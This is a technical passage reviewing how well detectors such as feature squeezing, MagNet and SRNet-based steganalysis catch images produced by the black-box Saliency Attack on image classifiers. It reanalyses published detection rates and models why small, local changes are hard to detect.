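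The Saliency Attack also stops as soon as the label changes, so a detector based on confidence might catch many of its images, however small and faint the changes are. An attacker who knew this could continue the search until the wrong label scored well above the others, but this would take more queries and probably a larger change. As far as we know, nobody has tested either such a detector or this longer search with the Saliency Attack.

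### Reconstruction, frequencies and object parts

MagNet trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on clean images only. The autoencoder should rebuild clean images well and adversarial ones badly, so a large difference between the input and its reconstruction suggests an attack. MagNet can also clean the input by passing the reconstruction to the classifier in place of the original. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested only the detector, using the reconstruction error.

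MagNet caught 94.0% of Square images on CIFAR-10, but its detection rate for the pixel attack was practically the same as its false-positive rate. It also did poorly against JSMA, a white-box attack that also changes few pixels, catching 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.9% on Tiny ImageNet. MagNet did better against the pixel attack on simpler images, catching 74.5% on the handwritten digits and 45.8% on the house numbers.

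A rough calculation suggests why these results differ and which one applies to the Saliency Attack. If the autoencoder removed an attack's changes completely, the average reconstruction error per value would rise by about the size of the change averaged over the whole image. That is about 0.125 for Square Attack at 32 steps out of 255, 0.0024 for an attack that changes five pixels of a 32 by 32 image by 0.5 each, and 0.0017 for the Saliency Attack, which changes 3.4% of values by 0.05. The Saliency Attack's figure is much closer to the pixel attack's than to Square Attack's, so MagNet would probably miss it. Aldahdooh and colleagues also report that MagNet scales poorly to high-resolution images and has many false positives on them.

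Frequency-based detectors have a related difficulty. They split an image into coarse and fine patterns, usually with a Fourier or similar transform, and check whether some of the bands have more energy than normal. The total energy of a change is the same whether it is summed over pixels or frequencies, so altering 3.4% of values by 0.05 adds only 3.4% as much energy as altering all of them by that amount. But the Saliency Attack's blocks have sharp edges, which put some of this energy into the fine patterns, where a natural picture has little. It is hard to guess which effect would matter more, and none of the eight detectors that Aldahdooh and colleagues tested is frequency-based.

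Another detector in their review, UnMask, checks whether an object has the features expected from its label. If the classifier labels a picture of a bicycle "bird", UnMask extracts the object's features, such as its parts, compares them with those expected of a bird, and should find a mismatch. The Saliency Attack changes the main object only faintly, so people can still recognise its parts. UnMask therefore looks promising against this attack, provided that the change doesn't also mislead the program that extracts the parts. UnMask's published tests used BIM and PGD, two white-box attacks that can change the whole image.

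### Recent detectors

Square Attack is still a common black-box test in newer work. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between layers, and tests it against Square Attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 5,000 queries. It also tests the detector against SimBA, the search behind the object-attentional attack, with 1,000 queries and no mask to confine it to the object. SimBA received no information about the detector's score, so this test was not adaptive.

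The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's position in two spaces, one made of the classifier's features and the other of the image's rounded pixel values. To round a pixel, the detector scales its value to a whole number, then moves it down or up to the nearest prime, depending on a secret bit. At a coarse setting, for example, 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41. An attack should move the image a long way in the feature space but leave its neighbours in the rounded space much the same. The detector computes six measures of this mismatch, and a trained classifier turns them into a decision.

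Kaul and colleagues report strong detection across many attacks, including adaptive ones, and offer mathematical guarantees. The guarantees describe an attack by its L-infinity limit, which ignores how much of the image changes. One term in them bounds how far an attack can spread out an image's neighbourhood, and it grows with √d times this limit, where d is the number of values in the image. With a limit of 0.05 on a 256 by 256 colour image, that product is 22.17, which is the L2 size of a change to every value by the full limit. The Saliency Attack's mean L2 is 3.63, about a sixth of that. Because the term is an upper bound, it still holds for a local change, but it does not show that such a change moves the features far enough to be caught.

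Dai and colleagues describe no attempt to make the Saliency Attack evade the detectors. Aldahdooh and colleagues included a high-confidence white-box attack that earlier researchers had used against detectors such as LID, but their pixel and Square attacks were not designed to evade any detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, notes that adaptive attacks can often bypass detectors that appear reliable against ordinary attacks. Its final evaluation therefore uses attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. Aldahdooh and colleagues list kernel density, LID and MagNet among the detectors that earlier researchers had circumvented. Circumventing a detector would be harder for a black-box attacker, because the search needs some sign of whether the detector has flagged an image. A service that openly rejects suspicious images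 provides that sign with every query.

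## How often does feature squeezing catch them?

Feature squeezing caught 21.2% of the Saliency Attack's images, the lowest rate among the attacks that Dai and colleagues compared. The inventors of feature squeezing had reported a rate of 85.9% on photographs from the same collection, but they tested it against white-box attacks, most of which aimed for a particular wrong label.

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) starts from the idea that an image file holds more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker room to hide a change. Simplified ("squeezed") copies lack some of that detail. The classifier should therefore give them nearly the same scores as the original if the photograph is clean, but may give them very different scores if it is adversarial.

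### Three ways to simplify a picture

Xu and colleagues found that the best version for ImageNet makes three copies of each image, with the settings 5-bit, 2×2 and 11-3-4.

The 5-bit copy has 32 levels for each colour of a pixel, numbered from 0 to 31, instead of the 256 in an ordinary image file. The program takes each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by 31, rounds the result to a whole number and divides by 31. For example, 0.39 becomes 12.09, then 12, and finally 0.387.

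The 2×2 copy comes from median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with a middle value from a window containing that pixel and its neighbours to the left, above, and above left. The program takes the larger of the two middle values, which is the second highest of the four. A single bright pixel on a plain background therefore disappears, because every window that contains it also contains three ordinary pixels.

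Non-local smoothing produces the 11-3-4 copy. For each 3-by-3-pixel patch, the program searches an 11-by-11-pixel area for similar patches and averages them. The 4 is the filter strength. Random noise tends to cancel out in the average, while an object's outline survives because the program averages it with other pieces of outline.

He, Wei and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that reducing the colour depth removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. The Saliency Attack makes moderately small changes to compact groups of pixels, so it fits neither case.

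### From three copies to one alarm

For each copy, the detector adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities:

score = Σ | pₖ(x) − pₖ(x_sq) | [over all classes k]

Here pₖ(x) and pₖ(x_sq) are the probabilities that the classifier assigns to class k for the submitted image and its squeezed copy. The sum is the L1 distance between the two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and of a different class afterwards.

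Suppose a classifier gives an altered photograph of a beagle a probability of 0.90 for "basset", 0.06 for "beagle" and 0.04 for all other classes combined. After median smoothing, it gives 0.20 for "basset", 0.70 for "beagle" and 0.10 for the rest. If none of the other classes loses probability, the absolute differences are 0.70, 0.64 and 0.06, and the score is their sum, 1.40.

The detector keeps the highest of the three scores, because the defender doesn't know which copy will expose a given attack. It flags the image if that score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues choose the threshold using only clean images, so that the detector flags at most 5% of those in the training half of their data.

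For the ImageNet detector this threshold is 1.2128, which is high. The score is twice the amount of probability that moves between classes, so the detector raises an alarm only when more than 60% of the probability moves, and the label can change with less movement than that.

Smoothing is the main reason for the high threshold, because it also disturbs clean images. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the 2×2 median reduced a classifier's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 69.7% to 65.4%, whereas 5-bit rounding reduced it only to 69.4%. A detector with rounding alone could use a threshold of 0.35. In the combined detector, the rounded copy has to reach 1.2128 like the others, so it rarely leads to a detection unless the effect of rounding is drastic. Xu and colleagues expect a separate threshold for each squeezer to work better.

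### What the inventors found on ImageNet

Xu and colleagues attacked MobileNet, a small classifier designed for phones, with nine white-box attacks, each on 100 ImageNet photographs. They used half the resulting images to set the detector's threshold and the other half to test it. The detector caught 85.94% of the successful adversarial examples and flagged 8.33% of clean images, somewhat above their 5% target. It also flagged 25% of the failed attempts.

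The table gives the percentage detection rate for each attack. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient, and BIM takes several smaller ones. DeepFool looks for the nearest wrong label. Carlini and Wagner's three CW attacks each search for the smallest change, using one of the usual measures of size.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Next class in the list | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 43.4 | – | – |
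| BIM | 64.4 | – | – |
| DeepFool | 78.6 | – | – |
| CW, L-infinity | – | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| CW, L2 | – | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| CW, L0 | – | 98.2 | 100.0 |

The L0 attack is the only one of these that changes few pixels. It altered between 0.3% and 0.5% of them, and the largest change in each image averaged about 0.9, so the images look speckled. Median smoothing is well suited to removing such specks. On its own, it caught 98.2% of the L0 images aimed at the next class and all of those aimed at the least likely class. Rounding alone, at the 5-bit setting, caught 47.3% and 100%. These figures are weak evidence of how well either method would catch a faint, solid block.

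The three lowest detection rates in the table all belong to untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern, with rates of 20.8% to 77.4% for the three untargeted attacks and at least 83.7% for each targeted one. The Saliency Attack is also untargeted, so its detection rate would probably be well below 85.9% before accounting for its small area.

Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM escape detection more often than the CW attacks because they make larger changes, and the squeezers are best at removing small ones. FGSM's mean L2 on ImageNet was 3.01. The Saliency Attack's is 3.63, though its changes cover a much smaller area. The detector caught nearly all of the L0 attack's examples despite their even larger L2, so the arrangement of a change evidently matters as well as its size.

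### Other tests against black-box attacks

Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors, including feature squeezing. The table gives feature squeezing's detection rates against Square Attack and the pixel attack, and its false-positive rate in the last column, all in per cent.

| Dataset | Square | Pixel | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 74.8 | 98.8 | 5.1 |
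| CIFAR-10 | 17.8 | 67.2 | 5.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.7 | 11.0 | 5.3 |

The detection rate falls sharply as the pictures become more varied, while the false-positive rate hardly changes. The 11.0% detection rate for the pixel attack on Tiny ImageNet is surprising, because a median filter should remove a few strongly altered pixels. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the poor results to squeezers that can only handle small distortions. That explanation fits Square Attack, which they ran at high strength, better than it fits the pixel attack.

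The classifier may be part of the problem. In a short companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used a CIFAR-10 classifier that got only 78.3% of clean images right. With a threshold chosen for overall accuracy, the 2×2 median filter caught 95.3% of adversarial examples but also flagged 20.3% of clean images. They blame the classifier, whose predictions on many clean images changed when the image was smoothed. A defender who wants only 5% false alarms with such a classifier has to raise the threshold and let more attacks through. That could have happened on Tiny ImageNet, with its 200 classes, but Aldahdooh and colleagues did not check.

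### The test on the Saliency Attack

Dai and colleagues used the same set-up for both of their detectors, feature squeezing and a steganalysis classifier. They generated adversarial examples with the Saliency Attack and six other methods, and limited each change to 0.05 as in their main experiment. They trained the steganalysis classifier on 1,000 clean images and the matching adversarial ones. Feature squeezing needed no training, and they ran its inventors' code with the recommended ImageNet settings. They then tested on another 1,000 samples, and the steganalysis classifier did better than feature squeezing against every attack.

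The target was probably Inception v3, because the Saliency Attack's success rates in this test (93.6% overall and 86.2% within the visibility cut-off) are identical to those in the experiment on 1,000 images that compared searches with and without the mask.

The last column of the table below shows the share of attempts that both fool the classifier and get past feature squeezing. It is each attack's success rate multiplied by the share of its images that the detector missed, assuming that Dai and colleagues measured detection on successful examples only.

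| Attack | Success | Detected | Successful and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 93.6% | 21.2% | 73.8% |
| Square-sal | 97.1% | 26.1% | 71.8% |
| TVDBA | 96.9% | 26.5% | 71.2% |
| Parsimonious-sal | 96.7% | 29.7% | 68.0% |
| Parsimonious | 98.2% | 33.3% | 65.5% |
| Square | 99.7% | 47.8% | 52.0% |

The Saliency Attack has the lowest detection rate, but it also fails more often, which nearly offsets that advantage. When both are counted, it leads Square-sal by two percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce with 1,000 images per attack. The 4.9-point gap in detection is less likely to be due to chance.

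In the thesis, Dai counts an example as a success only if it fools the model within the query limit, but neither the thesis nor the preprint explicitly applies this rule to the detection rates. If the 21.2% is a share of all 1,000 images, including failures, the final column can't be calculated exactly. Xu and colleagues found that feature squeezing flags failed attempts much less often than successful ones, so nearly all the flagged images would be successes. Subtracting all the flagged images from the successes gives about 72% for the Saliency Attack and 71% for Square-sal, an even smaller lead.

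Most of the drop in detection seems to come from the mask, at least for Square Attack. Confining that attack to the salient region (Square-sal) cuts its detection rate from 47.8% to 26.1%. The Saliency Attack reduces the altered area much further, changing roughly a tenth as many values as Square-sal, but its detection rate is only five points lower. The mask makes little difference for Parsimonious Attack, lowering its detection rate from 33.3% to 29.7%.

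The Saliency Attack's main advantage appears when the image also has to get past a person. If the detector is equally likely to miss visible and faint changes, about 68% of Saliency attempts succeed, stay within the MAD cut-off of 30 and escape feature squeezing. The figure is about 17% for both Square-sal and TVDBA, and 1% for Square Attack. The Saliency Attack is therefore a greater threat than a masked Square Attack mainly to services that use human reviewers as well as feature squeezing.

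### Why a faint block might survive squeezing

Dai and colleagues expected that changing only a small area would put their attack at greater risk of detection, because a squeezer would have less to remove. They attribute the low detection rate to their "effective perturbation" without explaining further. The arithmetic of the squeezers may explain it.

On the 5-bit scale, neighbouring levels are 1/31, or about 0.032, apart. A change of 0.05 is 1.55 levels, so rounding can't erase it. For example, a pixel raised from 0.39 to 0.44 goes from level 12 to level 14, which slightly enlarges the change to 0.065. With other starting values, the change shrinks to one level, or 0.032. FGSM's mean change on ImageNet was only 0.008, about a quarter of a level. Rounding removes a change of that size from about three pixels in four and enlarges it to a full level in the rest.

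The 2×2 median also leaves most of a solid block in place. Inside the block, all four pixels in the window have moved by the same amount, so their median has too. The filter changes only the border. Because it takes the larger of the two middle values, a 16 by 16 block on a plain background grows from 256 pixels to 285 if the attack raises its pixel values, and shrinks to 225 if the attack lowers them.

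The table compares three changes to a flat area where every pixel has the value 0.39.

| Change | After 5-bit rounding | After the 2×2 median |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel raised by 0.5 | Remains | Disappears |
| Every pixel raised by 0.008 | Disappears | Remains |
| A block of 16 by 16 raised by 0.05 | Remains | Remains, slightly larger |

Non-local smoothing probably leaves the block intact too. The filter averages similar patches, and the patches most similar to one in the middle of the block are other raised patches.

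Real photographs are more complicated than this example. The median filter smooths away textures such as fur along with part of the attack, and the Saliency Attack reverses the direction of change in some smaller blocks, down to single pixels. The filter would remove many of these fine details, and the attack may depend on them. Still, the example suggests why Square Attack is easier to catch. That attack starts from stripes one pixel wide, and the 2×2 median removes a lowered stripe that lies between two raised ones.

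A coarser scale might work better against the faint blocks. On a 3-bit scale, which has eight levels, a change of 0.05 is about a third of the gap between levels, so rounding would erase it from roughly two-thirds of the pixels. With rounding alone on ImageNet, Xu and colleagues caught 75.1% of attacks at 3 bits and 60.6% at 5 bits, but their best combination of squeezers included the 5-bit setting. Dai and colleagues tested only that combination.

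The high threshold may matter as much as the squeezers. The Saliency Attack stops once the wrong label is as probable as the right one, so its images often end up with nearly equal probabilities for the two. Suppose the right label is "beagle", and the attack stops with probabilities of 0.48 for "basset", 0.47 for "beagle" and 0.05 for the rest. Even if squeezing undid the attack completely and made the classifier certain of "beagle", the score would be only 2 × (1 − 0.47) = 1.06, below the alarm threshold of 1.2128. Recovering the right label would trigger the alarm only if the probability of "beagle" was below about 0.39 when the attack stopped.

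Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks where they could to produce confidently wrong labels, which leave much more probability for squeezing to move back to the original label. Square Attack makes large changes from its first query and can jump well past the point where the two labels are tied, which may also help explain its higher detection rate. So stopping early could help the Saliency Attack evade feature squeezing, though it might expose the attack to a detector based on confidence.

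A near-tie can't fully explain the result, however. Boundary Attack also keeps its images close to the line between two labels, yet feature squeezing caught 64.5% of them in the preprint (the thesis leaves this attack out of the detection test). Those images carried far more noise than the others, and smoothing may have changed them so much that the classifier's output shifted anyway. Repeating the test and recording each image's final class probabilities would show how much the near-tie contributes.

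### The missing false-positive rate

The preprint and the thesis report neither a false-positive rate for feature squeezing nor the threshold Dai and colleagues used. This makes it hard to judge the detector from its 21.2% detection rate. If it also flags 5% of clean images, it is weak but somewhat informative, since it flags adversarial images about four times as often as clean ones. If it flags 20% of clean images, it is barely better than guessing.

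Kaul and colleagues use feature squeezing as a baseline for their 2026 detector. They run only the 2×2 median filter and set its threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20%. The choice of threshold can change the detection rate a great deal. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector of Xu and colleagues caught 84.5% of successful attacks when it flagged 4.9% of clean images. When they raised the threshold to reduce false alarms to 1.3%, it caught 61.9%.

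Reusing the published threshold of 1.2128 would not establish how often feature squeezing can catch these attacks on Inception v3, because Xu and colleagues set it for MobileNet. Inception v3 is more accurate, and its output on clean photographs may shift less under squeezing. If so, the threshold would produce fewer false alarms than they reported, and a defender could lower it to catch more attacks without exceeding the reported false-alarm rate.

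In the abstract of the April 2023 journal version, Dai and colleagues call the Saliency Attack "robust to different detection-based defenses". Their feature-squeezing results support a narrower claim, that it was the hardest of the tested attacks to detect at one threshold, assuming every attack faced the same one. The order could differ at another threshold, particularly between attacks whose detection rates were only a few points apart. Dai and colleagues could have measured the detector's false-positive rate by running it on the clean originals of their test images, which they already had.

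## Can a classifier be trained to recognise them?

Trained classifiers have caught more than 90% of some very faint adversarial images, but those came from white-box attacks. Dai and colleagues' classifier caught only 50.4% of the Saliency Attack's images, again the lowest rate among the attacks they compared. They interpret this as random guessing, but that is doubtful. Their classifier also learned from far fewer photographs than the more successful ones did.

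### Why steganalysis networks suit faint noise

Steganography hides a message in a picture by altering some of its pixel values, often by a single step out of 255. Detecting these changes is much the same problem as detecting faint adversarial changes, because in both cases the alterations are far smaller than the normal variation in pixel values across the picture.

Ordinary image classifiers are poorly suited to recognising localised adversarial examples because they use pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their average or maximum. Pooling helps a classifier recognise a dog wherever it appears in the image, but it weakens fine detail. If one value in a group of four rises by 1, the average rises by only 0.25.

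Steganalysis programs try to remove the picture and keep the noise. They predict each pixel from its neighbours and study the error, called the residual. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the values 100, 101, 102 and 103, so each differs from the one before by 1. Raising the third by 13 changes the differences to 1, 14 and −12, and the last two stand out in a smooth area.

*Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used two sets of hand-designed features from steganalysis. SPAM has 686 features, which record how likely each difference between neighbouring pixels is, given the two differences before it. The Spatial Rich Model (SRM) has 34,671. It predicts pixels in 45 ways and counts how often each combination of four neighbouring prediction errors occurs.

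Boroumand, Chen and Fridrich describe SRNet, a neural network that learns its own filters, in *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019). They greatly enlarged the front part of the network, which computes the residuals, and left out pooling there to avoid suppressing the faint signal.

### The test on seven attacks

Dai and colleagues started from *Pytorch implementation of SRNet*, an unofficial version already trained to find hidden messages. Its developer reports 89.43% accuracy on one hiding method, close to the 89.77% in the original paper.

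Dai and colleagues then trained the network further on their own 1,000 clean images and the adversarial versions of them. All seven attacks used the same photographs, so the training set had 7,000 adversarial images but only 1,000 different scenes. They made 100 passes through this set.

The table combines the detection rates with the share of values each attack changed in the main experiment on Inception v3. As with feature squeezing, the last column is based on the assumption that the detection rates cover only successful examples.

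| Attack | Values changed | Detected | Successful and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 3.4% | 50.4% | 46.4% |
| TVDBA | 19.8% | 61.9% | 36.9% |
| Square-sal | 34.3% | 63.1% | 35.8% |
| Parsimonious-sal | 35.5% | 67.6% | 31.3% |
| Square | 99.0% | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Parsimonious | 100.0% | 89.7% | 10.1% |

The Saliency Attack has a clearer advantage here than against feature squeezing. Even allowing for its lower success rate, it gets past both the target model and the detector about ten percentage points more often than any other attack in the table.

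The detection rate rises steadily with the share of values changed. Confining Square Attack or Parsimonious Attack to the salient region lowers its detection rate by about 22 percentage points. The Saliency Attack's rate is 13 points below that of Square-sal, the confined version of Square Attack.

Boundary Attack doesn't fit this pattern. It changed nearly every value, and by larger amounts than the other attacks, yet the classifier caught only 68.0% of its images in the preprint. This is possibly because the other six attacks all build their changes from blocks, so training on one may have helped the network recognise the rest. Boundary Attack produces coarse textures instead, and it supplied only a seventh of the adversarial training images.

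### Does 50.4% mean guessing?

Dai and colleagues describe the result as "nearly 50% accuracy/detection rate" and conclude that the changes are so hard to see that the classifier struggled to converge and ended up guessing. Dai keeps this explanation in the thesis. But accuracy and detection rate are different measures. Accuracy is the share of all images, clean and adversarial, that the classifier labels correctly, so guessing gives about 50% when there are equal numbers of each. Detection rate is the share of adversarial images that the classifier flags, and a rate of 50% shows guessing only if it also flags half of the clean images.

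Neither the preprint nor the thesis gives the false-positive rate. If the figures are detection rates, the classifier's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images also depends on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Accuracy, Saliency | Accuracy, Square-sal | Accuracy, Parsimonious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73% | 79% | 92% |
| 20% | 65% | 72% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 57% | 70% |

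The figures are probably detection rates. Dai and colleagues also use the label "DR" for the feature-squeezing results, including the 21.2% for the Saliency Attack. That 21.2% can hardly be accuracy on balanced data, because a defender could then reverse every answer and be right 78.8% of the time.

Suppose they are accuracies after all. Dai and colleagues describe training one network on all seven attacks, so its false-positive rate should be the same for each attack, provided that the clean test images are the same. Call this rate f and the detection rate D. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images,

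accuracy = (D + 1 − f) / 2

For the Parsimonious Attack, 0.897 = (D + 1 − f) / 2, where D is the share of adversarial images the classifier detects and f is the share of clean images it wrongly flags. Since D cannot exceed 1, f can be at most 20.6%. For the Saliency Attack, 0.504 = (D + 1 − f) / 2, so D is only 0.8 points higher than f. If f is the same for both attacks, D is at most 21.4%. The classifier would then miss at least 78.6% of the Saliency Attack's images, which is much worse for the defender than a detection rate of 50.4%.

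Even so, the network would still have converged, since it separated the Parsimonious Attack's images from clean ones with 89.7% accuracy. It would have treated the Saliency Attack's images much like clean photographs.

### Results with more training data

Dai and colleagues do not report a detector trained on the Saliency Attack alone. In the mixed training set, six out of seven adversarial images came from other attacks, most of which were easier to recognise, so the network could reduce its errors substantially without learning much about the Saliency Attack.

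Training a classifier on adversarial examples can make it much better at detecting similar ones. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples*, used adversarial changes to disguise hidden messages from steganalysis networks. The changes fooled networks that had not trained on such images, but a network that had trained on them detected them easily, because the changes had made the images more distinguishable from clean ones.

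The number of different photographs may matter too. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, note that steganalysis networks need large image collections and techniques such as data augmentation to converge. They trained SRNet on 15,651 pairs of clean and adversarial ImageNet photographs, and flipped or rotated some pairs for variety. All the adversarial training images came from FGSM, the single-step white-box attack.

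They tested the network on FGSM and three other white-box attacks, with the threshold set for 5% false positives. The table also shows results for SRM, which they applied only to the image's brightness, and for a related set of colour features. We have converted the L2 distances to the scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Mean L2 | SRM | Colour features | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.12 | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
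| PGD | 0.33 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| CW | 0.38 | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 0.73 | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

It seems unlikely that the Saliency Attack's changes are too small for SRNet to find. SRNet caught 93.3% of the PGD images, and the Saliency Attack's mean L2 of 3.63 is eleven times that of PGD. PGD's changes were also sparse. Its L2 was 84 on the scale from 0 to 255, and every pixel value in the finished image was a whole number, so each altered value added at least 1 to the sum of squares. An image with that L2 can differ from the original in at most 84², or 7,056, of its 150,528 values, which is less than 5%. The Saliency Attack changes a similar share of values, by about 13 steps each.

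The way colour was handled may also explain the weaker result. The instructions for the unofficial SRNet point users to BOSSbase, a collection of greyscale photographs, but the ImageNet photographs are in colour. Dai and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the network. If they converted the photographs to greyscale, changes to different colour channels could partly cancel out. Bonnet and colleagues' colour features caught 11 to 16 percentage points more images than the brightness-only SRM, though the two feature sets also differ in other ways.

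Liu and colleagues used even more photographs (25,000 for training and 10,000 for testing) and trained a separate detector for each attack. Against the CW attack, SRM caught 90.9% of adversarial images and flagged 11.9% of clean ones. Bonnet and colleagues could not get results this good with SRM. They suggest that their attacks may have been finer, or that rounding pixel values to whole numbers may explain the difference.

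None of these studies tested a local black-box attack, so they don't show that more training data would solve the problem. But they suggest that the 50.4% is more likely the result of one limited training run than the best steganalysis can do.

### Changes that keep neighbouring pixels together

The Saliency Attack's changes could be harder to detect than expected from their size because of how they are arranged. When an attack raises a whole block by the same amount, the differences between neighbouring pixels inside it stay the same. In one colour channel of a 16 by 16 block, only the 32 horizontal differences at the left and right edges change, whereas raising 256 isolated pixels by the same amount would change 512. The search also reverses the change in some smaller blocks, which adds edges, but a filter that compares neighbouring pixels still has fewer altered differences to detect than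 in scattered noise.

Dong, Han and colleagues (2020) deliberately used this principle in a white-box attack two years before the Saliency Attack. In *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, they argue that ordinary attacks are vulnerable to steganalysis because they change each pixel independently, while natural images are locally smooth. Their attack changes only the salient region and applies the same change to every pixel within a superpixel. They report that it is significantly more robust to steganalysis than existing methods.

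Dai and colleagues class this as a transfer attack that finds the salient region with class activation mapping, which requires access to a model's internals. It is therefore not a query-based black-box attack. Its result supports the idea that smooth, local changes are harder to detect, but can't be used as a detection rate for the Saliency Attack.

Superpixels may also hide the changes better than square blocks, because their borders tend to fall on edges already in the picture. The Saliency Attack's blocks can cut across fur or sky, and they start on a fixed grid. A classifier trained on this attack alone might learn to detect abrupt changes along the grid lines.

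Bonnet and colleagues went further and borrowed methods from steganography to disguise adversarial images. Their method takes the output of a white-box attack and chooses whole-number pixel values that keep the wrong label while making the image harder to detect. It assigns a cost to every possible change:

cost = ℓ² / σ²

Here ℓ is the size of the change, and σ² measures how much the picture varies around that pixel. If σ² is 16 in a patch of fur and 1 in a patch of sky, a change of 2 steps has a penalty of 0.25 in the fur and 4 in the sky. GINA, the most effective version, also divides the penalty by 9 when a change goes in the same direction as earlier changes nearby, including those in other colour channels.

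GINA reduced SRNet's detection rate for PGD from 93.3% to 20.7%, although it increased the mean L2 from 0.33 to 0.91. The share of attempts that fooled both the target model and the detector rose from 5.9% to 69.9%. SRNet had not been trained on these disguised images, so retraining might restore some of its detection rate.

The colour features did even worse against GINA, catching only 3.8%, below their false-positive rate of 5%. This weakens an argument that Liu and colleagues make for handcrafted features. In the preprint, they argue that attackers cannot directly apply the usual methods of fooling a second neural network to their detector, because it isn't a neural network. In the published version, they say only that doing so is hard. But an attacker may not need to attack the detector directly, since GINA defeated the features by following general rules for hiding changes.

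GINA needs the target model's gradients, which a black-box attacker lacks. But the penalty for changing a pixel depends only on the image, so a black-box attacker could use it to favour textured blocks during the search. We know of no test of such an attack.

### How much should a small area help the attacker?

A simple model helps separate the effect of area from the quirks of one training run. Suppose a detector has removed the predictable part of an image, leaving N values of independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation s. An attack shifts k of these values by e, either up or down. The detector computes the energy by dividing each of the N values by s, squaring it and adding up the results.

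For a clean image, the energy has a mean of N and a standard deviation of √(2N). The attack raises the mean by k(e/s)², so in standard deviations the shift is

shift = k(e/s)² / √(2N)

A 256 by 256 colour image has N = 196,608 values. We set e/s to 0.5, which corresponds to changes of 0.05 in noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The detection rates in the table assume a threshold that gives 1% false positives.

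| Values changed | Values tested | Shift, in standard deviations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 78 | Almost 100% |
| 3.4% | All | 2.7 | 63% |
| 3.4% | The salient 35% | 4.5 | 98% |
| 3.4% | Exactly the 3.4% changed | 14.5 | Almost 100% |

Changing only a small area helps the attacker a lot if the detector tests the whole image, because noise from the untouched pixels hides most of the signal. Much of that advantage disappears if the detector tests only the altered region. The defender can look for this region by running a salient-object model, as the attacker does, and a faint change is unlikely to alter the mask much.

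#### Image size

In the model, if an image has four times as many values, an attacker can change only twice as many of them while keeping the shift at 2.7. This resembles the square-root law in steganography, under which the amount of information a sender can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows only with the square root of the number of pixels.

Unlike a sender, who can choose a shorter message, an adversarial attacker has to change enough values to alter the label. If that still took 3.4% of the values in a 512 by 512 image, the shift would double to 5.3, so larger images might favour the defender. Liu and colleagues found that their features did not work very well on CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST, which they attribute to the small size of the images.

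#### Where the model breaks down

In the model, the detector uses the exact noise level. If the true level were 1% higher than the one it used, the energy of a clean image would rise by 6.3 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of the local attack. The noise level also varies within a picture. In a smooth area where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same change to the pixels would have 100 times the effect.

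The energy test also ignores patterns. With the same formula and noise, the PGD changes in the study by Bonnet and colleagues would shift the energy by only about 0.02 standard deviations, yet SRNet detected 93.3% of them. A trained network can evidently find regularities that the sum of squares misses. However, the model also leaves out the comparison of neighbouring pixels, which would remove much of a uniform block's signal before the test began. The table therefore illustrates the effect of area and location, but its detection rates are not predictions for SRNet.

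#### Using the location in practice

Knowing the likely location seems to help real detectors too. Boroumand and colleagues improved SRNet by giving it a second input, the selection channel, which shows where a steganographer is likely to make changes.

Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to adversarial images. Their detector runs its own attacks on the submitted image, aiming for 100 randomly chosen labels, and gives more weight to the pixels these attacks tend to change. Against the CW attack, this weighting raised SPAM's detection rate from 67.8% to 83.0% and reduced its false-positive rate from 30.4% to 19.8%. SRM's detection rate rose less, from 90.9% to 93.4%, and its false-positive rate fell from 11.9% to 7.7%.

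Defenders have an advantage because they can compute gradients for their own classifier and a black-box attacker cannot. Dai and colleagues observe that the Saliency Attack's changes roughly match the bright areas of a gradient map. A defender could therefore give SRNet such a map as its second input, but we have found no test of this on the Saliency Attack.

A detector can also search for the altered area by testing many parts of the image and keeping the highest score, which statisticians call a scan statistic. Suppose it tests each of the Saliency Attack's 256 starting blocks. In the model, changing a whole block in all three colours shifts its energy by 4.9 standard deviations. Testing more blocks makes a high score more likely by chance, so the threshold has to be about 4.2 standard deviations to keep false alarms to 1% of clean images. If nine blocks are altered, at least one would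 almost certainly exceed that threshold.

This test tolerates errors in the noise level better than a test of the whole image, because the attack raises an altered block's energy by 25% but the whole image's by less than 1%. The test is harder to apply to real photographs, since the fine detail in two clean blocks can easily differ by more than 25%. A working version would have to estimate how much detail each block normally contains, perhaps from the blocks around it.

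## Do detectors built for small or local changes catch them?

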